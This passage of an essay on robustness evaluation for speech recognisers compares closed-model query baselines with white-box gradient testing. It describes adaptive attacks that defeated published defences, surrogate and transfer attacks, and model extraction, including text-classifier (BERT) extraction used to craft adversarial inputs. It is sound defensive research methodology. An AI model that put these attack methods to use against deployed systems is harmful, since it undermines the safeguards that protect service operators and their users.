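Defences can also change which attack looks strongest. Liao and colleagues tested Muting Whisper, an attack designed to make the recogniser output nothing. It gave a WER of 99.5% on the ordinary version of Whisper small, the highest of any attack they tried. On versions with adversarial training, its WER fell almost to the level for unaltered speech, while their own feature attack still caused high error rates. The temporal dependency detector had separated gradient-based adversarial audio from normal speech very well, but Abdullah and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing against Kenansville, an attack that was not designed with the detector in mind.

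## The argument for starting from the closed-model baseline

Yang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker no access to the model's weights because they thought this matched how people encounter speech recognisers. Open-model tests assume that the attacker can get the target's gradients, which the researchers write is "generally not true for real-world speech-based applications".

Many other researchers start from open-model attacks. Shah and colleagues' 2025 benchmark uses only these, although Nafez and colleagues' 2026 study of fine-tuned recognisers starts from an attacker who lacks the private weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting in adversarial robustness research as a whole. Starting from the closed-model score is therefore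 the practice of one line of work, and it needs to be justified.

Calling a closed-model score the "starting point" could mean three things. The score could be the most realistic estimate of the damage an attacker will do, a minimum standard that every system must meet before harder tests, or the reference for judging defences. Yang and colleagues used it in the third way when they compared the 91.94% of attacks that failed against their detector with the 7.31% that failed against undefended recognisers.

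A closed-model baseline can give a realistic estimate of robustness only if the attacker is realistic in every respect, including the number of queries, the loudness of the noise and the reason for attacking. If the baseline is used as a minimum requirement, the attacker doesn't have to be realistic, because a recogniser that fails against a weak attacker also fails against a strong one. If it is used as a reference for comparison, it is fair only if the attack suits the defended system about as well as the undefended one.

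The argument for starting from the closed-model score goes roughly like this:

1. Companies keep the weights of their deployed recognisers secret.
2. An attacker without the weights has no gradients.
3. An evaluation should measure the attacks that a system will face.
4. If an attacker without the weights already succeeds, testing one who has them adds little.

Yang and colleagues state that users cannot access the weights or gradients of a deployed model, and their preference for "empirical" settings suggests that they want to measure the attacks a system will face. They never claim that the stronger, open-model test adds little. Without something like that claim, the argument shows only that the closed-model test is worth running at some point, not that it should come first.

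### Are the weights secret?

The premise fits a service that runs on the company's servers and sends customers only the results. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call this a closed system. They also describe "invisible" systems, which reveal even less: the people whose behaviour they judge may not see the output at all. Their example is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers of checks and ends with the content classifier. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it.

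A platform that transcribed uploaded videos to look for banned speech could work the same way. Someone trying to evade it would see neither the weights nor the transcript, so even Yang and colleagues' attacker, who gets up to 10,000 answers per recording, would know more than a real one.

However, many products run on weights that anyone can download. OpenAI's transcription service was running Whisper large-v2 when ZQ-Attack tested it. Models inside phone apps may also be exposed. A 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. That figure covers all kinds of apps, and the share may differ for speech apps.

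Fine-tuning a public model and keeping the result private gives a company only limited protection. Perturbations prepared on public models raised the average WER of Nafez and colleagues' private versions to 92.6%. The company could also hide which public model it started from, but an attacker can prepare audio on several candidates at once.

The premise holds for some products but not others, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate the proportions. This hardly matters to a company testing its own product, because it knows where its weights came from. It matters more to researchers who publish closed-model scores for public recognisers, because the premise is false for the models they tested.

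### Gradients without the weights

The argument's premise is most plausible as a claim about the attacker's limited information. An attacker without the weights cannot compute the exact gradient, and one who sees only transcripts has very little information to guide the attack.

But Yang and colleagues' own zeroth-order attack estimates gradients, as they acknowledge in their table of access conditions. An attacker can also use gradients from a surrogate model without querying the target.

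Defenders of the premise can answer that estimating gradients takes thousands of queries and that gradients borrowed from a surrogate are only partly right for the target. That seems correct, but it turns the premise into a claim about degree. An attacker without the weights can still get gradients, but they require many queries, are inaccurate, or both. How many queries they require and how inaccurate they are depend on the query limit, what each query returns, and how closely the surrogate resembles the target. A closed-model baseline depends on all of these choices, while an open-model test avoids most of them because the tester has the exact gradient.

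Schwinn and colleagues also think that too many researchers compete to break proprietary language models, with results that others can't repeat or compare, and they urge academics to work on open models. This is a good reason to be wary of tests on commercial speech services, which can change without notice. It is a weaker objection to Yang and colleagues' work, because anyone can run a closed-model attack on a local copy of a public recogniser and publish the code.

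### What an evaluation is for

Security teams have limited time, which is an obvious reason to spend it on likely attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to estimate what an attack would cost the attacker, what damage it would do, and what a defence would cost, and to recommend the defence only if these estimates justify it. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when more common attacks already get past detection. Carlini and colleagues also say that a defence motivated by security should have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary.

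But they list two other reasons to test robustness. One is to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, even if nobody ever attacks it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. If a determined search finds nothing, chance events are unlikely to cause a failure either.

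The other reason is to measure how far machines still are from human abilities. Whisper large got about a third of the words wrong when PGD added noise that people could barely hear. This is a strange weakness in a model that otherwise transcribes so well, and it would be interesting even if no attacker ever exploited it. For both purposes, hiding the weights from the tester only makes the search for attacks less effective.

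A company selling voice assistants might answer that these projects are not its concern. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, saying that a spam detector whose attackers can't access the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. But they argue that all three purposes require some idea of the system's maximum vulnerability, and that testers should imagine an attacker who will take as long as necessary to develop the best attack. How much a company loses by ignoring that attacker depends on what real attackers do.

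### Evidence on real attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use adversarial examples and found very little. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. These 100 seemed to rely on simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping (20). Phishers have used tricks like these, which don't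 require a gradient, for decades.

This is probably the best evidence available, but the method could have missed the attacks the researchers were looking for. A page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain ones. The researchers also inspected screenshots by eye, so they might have missed a perturbation too faint to see. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be sure how anyone made a given page. In a 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

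More recent papers in other areas of security have responded to this argument in different ways. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, accepts it. It argues that real attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little to justify their drawbacks. It cites Apruzzese for the absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the argument by considering a second attacker, who follows the same procedure as its gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best one.

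None of these studies concerns speech, but their conclusion probably carries over, since people who want to misuse a speech system also have easier alternatives. For example, a burglar could play an ordinary recording of "open the door" while the owner is out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and observes that academics carried out some of them without malice, leaving it unclear who else would want to. Researchers also carried out the attacks on Siri, Alexa and Google's speech service described earlier.

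If real attackers are this unsophisticated, though, the closed-model baseline isn't realistic either. Somebody who evades a detector by blurring a logo seems about as unlikely to run an evolutionary search with 10,000 queries as to compute a gradient. The search might also be blocked. Apruzzese and colleagues report that one layer of Facebook's filter automatically blocks attacks that query the system repeatedly over a short time. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the more general point in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger pipeline.

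A 2021 competition gives some idea of what skilled people do when they can query a model freely. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors all rated them harmless. Each query returned a probability, so the contestants had score access. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records of the four teams that evaded every detector with every page.

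| Final rank | Total queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 | Knowledge of web pages |
| 2 | 343 | 41 | Knowledge of web pages |
| 3 | 608 | 12 | Knowledge of web pages |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

The fourth team averaged about 143 queries for each of 70 combinations of page and detector, for a total close to the 10,000 that Yang and colleagues allowed for a single recording. The table also shows why a query count is a poor measure of effort. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month before the winners, who kept their count low because they knew what score they had to beat.

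Yang and colleagues' score seems to overstate the threat from most real attackers, because it is based on an attacker far more persistent than the phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample. It could still understate the threat from a rare attacker who has a good surrogate model or the target model's weights.

### When the weaker attacker already succeeds

The evolutionary attack, for example, succeeded about 93% of the time against Yang and colleagues' undefended recognisers, so a developer could start work on a defence without waiting for a second test.

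For undefended models, then, the premise is mostly right. But it applies only when the weaker attack succeeds, and at 30 dB Kenansville barely affected DeepSpeech 2, while PGD did serious damage. As a minimum requirement, a closed-model test can show that a recogniser is unsafe, but passing it is only weak evidence of safety.

The closed-model attack, which is the weaker one, usually fails against a defended model. Either the defence has removed the vulnerability or the attack was not good enough to find it, and the closed-model score can't show which. For example, the temporal dependency detector did well in Yang and colleagues' test two years after Tramèr and colleagues had defeated it.

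The speech defence was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020, and the other 12 were for images. They substantially weakened all 13. By then researchers knew to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence. Almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the 13 defences had therefore already survived adaptive attacks by their own developers.

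One of these defences, mixup inference, blends each image with several others before classifying it, in the hope of diluting the perturbation. The table shows one image classifier's accuracy under different attacks.

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Defended, attack ignores the defence | 63.4% |
| Defended, developers' adaptive attack | about 57% |
| Defended, Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 43.9% |
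| Same classifier without the defence | 42.5% |

The defence appeared to add about 21 percentage points of accuracy. The developers' own adaptive attack cut this gain to about 15 points, and a better attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut it to 1.4. The developers had averaged several perturbations, each from an attack that didn't work well. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient calculation.

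Because of failures like this, Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it doesn't try to defeat the specific defence. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, applies the same standard to earlier work in its field. It says a detector whose developers never tried adaptive attacks offers no security guarantee against a future adversary, however well it did in their tests.

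An attack can be adaptive without using gradients, and Yang and colleagues' query attacks took the detector into account. But adapting an attack properly also involves working out why the defence stopped earlier attempts and designing a new loss to get round the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate this work. They also had the source code of every defence, which made the weak points much easier to find.

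Yang and colleagues, by contrast, ran the same two attacks on all five of their defences. This comparison may favour whichever defence the attacks are least suited to defeating. The undefended score still accurately measures how vulnerable the recognisers were beforehand, but the gap between it and a defended score does not reliably show how much the defence helped.

### The case for starting from the open-model setting

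In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers of security systems still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, because secrets about a design tend to get out, and a system that depends on them is at risk once they do. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to knowledge of the defence, while Schwinn and colleagues use it to support white-box testing. Access to the model also allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement.

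In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj regard gradient attacks that take the defence into account as the hardest to defend against. They expect a defence that survives these attacks to also work against attacks that lack gradients, run in real time or play the audio through the air.

Their own defence adds random noise to the recording 16 times, transcribes each noisy copy, and chooses each word by a vote across the transcripts. They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech to help it handle the added noise. The randomness makes each gradient unreliable, so their simulated attacker averaged 16 gradients at every step. With the defence in place, the attack caused a WER of 29% at 35 dB without averaging and 34% with it.

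| DeepSpeech 2 | Normal WER | PGD at 35 dB | PGD at 25 dB | PGD at 15 dB | SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Noise and voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |

These results are more informative than a closed-model score for a defended system, because the attacker had the weights and knew about the defence. The targeted attack needed about nine times as much noise amplitude as it did without the defence. Olivier and Raj describe the defence as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. That description is generous, because a perturbation at 35 dB still more than doubled the normal WER.

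The claim that such results carry over holds for closed-model attacks with the same goal and noise limit, provided the gradient attack was strong. But practical attacks often differ in those respects. Adversarial recordings that work when played over the air tend to need loud noise, and at 15 dB the defence made no difference to the WER under PGD. Other attacks use synthetic speech or rebuild the recording with a vocoder, so a limit on added noise doesn't describe them. Olivier and Raj report only gradient attacks, so their paper doesn't test how well its defence carries over to closed-model attacks.

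Starting from the open-model setting also depends on gradient attacks being strong, which they aren't in every domain. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models do worse than people who write deceptive prompts by hand, partly because text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Gradient attacks suit speech recognition much better because audio samples can change by tiny amounts.

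Open-model testing may also lead researchers to discard useful defences. A system that detects repeated queries does nothing against an attacker who has the weights, so it would show no benefit in an open-model test, yet it could protect a real service from most query attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unfair for reviewers to reject a paper just because its attacker has limited knowledge, if that attacker is likely.

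Apruzzese and colleagues said this in response to one of their reviewers, whose point they accepted. The reviewer had argued that it is reasonable to study a defence that holds up when the attacker can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Kerckhoffs' principle clearly rules out relying on the attacker's ignorance of the defence. It is harder to say whether it also rules out relying on secret weights, because the principle allows a system to have a secret key.

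### If the weights leaked

A company might argue that its recogniser's architecture is like a cipher's algorithm, which can be public, and that the weights are like the key. Carlini and colleagues say that a secret of this kind should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker should not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. A defence can draw new random numbers for each input, but it can't rely on keeping secret a fixed random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

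When a cryptographic key leaks, its owner can generate a new one almost instantly, and the new key can't be worked out from the old one. The owner of a speech recogniser has two main options if an employee posts a checkpoint, a saved copy of the recogniser's weights, on the internet.

The developer could fine-tune the leaked checkpoint, which takes fairly little compute. But the attacker could then use the leaked version as a close surrogate for the new model, and Nafez and colleagues found that even extensive fine-tuning gave little protection against attacks made this way.

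Training a new model from different starting weights would probably work better. Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of DeepSpeech separately, and attacks with an unrelated target phrase never transferred between them. However, untargeted attacks might still transfer, and the company would have to pay for the whole training run again. If the model runs on customers' devices, the company would also have to update every device. Yang and colleagues mention that online recognisers need frequent parameter updates anyway, but a routine update is presumably more like fine-tuning than retraining from scratch. The weights are therefore not easy to replace.

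Every transcript a closed model returns depends on its weights and reveals a little about them, so the practical question is whether an attacker can learn enough to be useful. In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the target, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them. *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models* (2022) describes what its researchers believed was the first attempt to steal a large speech model this way. They queried the target with a small number of selected audio clips and trained a model that came close to its performance.

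This doesn't show that an attacker could copy a commercial recogniser as easily, because the target in that study returned its internal representation of each clip, which contains far more information than a line of text. The copies of DeepSpeech also suggest that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar gradients.

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) directly links extraction to adversarial examples, though for models that classify text by sentiment or topic. The attacker trains a copy on the target's answers, uses the copy to craft adversarial text, and submits that text to the original. The nearest equivalent in speech is probably Devil's Whisper, but its substitute model only had to imitate the target well enough for ten commands, so it was far from a full copy of the recogniser.

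An attacker with an extracted copy of the target is still in the closed-model setting, because the copy's weights differ from the target's. A leaked checkpoint puts the attacker in the open-model setting, since anyone who downloads it can compute the target's exact gradients.

Weights are therefore a poor substitute for a cryptographic key, but companies still have good reason to hide them. Without the weights, an attacker has to pay for queries or use a surrogate, and Apruzzese and colleagues see raising the attacker's costs as the purpose of security measures generally. However, a leak can suddenly remove this protection. A company that had tested its defence only with query attacks would not know how it performs against someone with the weights. The company could run the open-model test after the leak, but anyone who had downloaded the checkpoint could run the same attacks.
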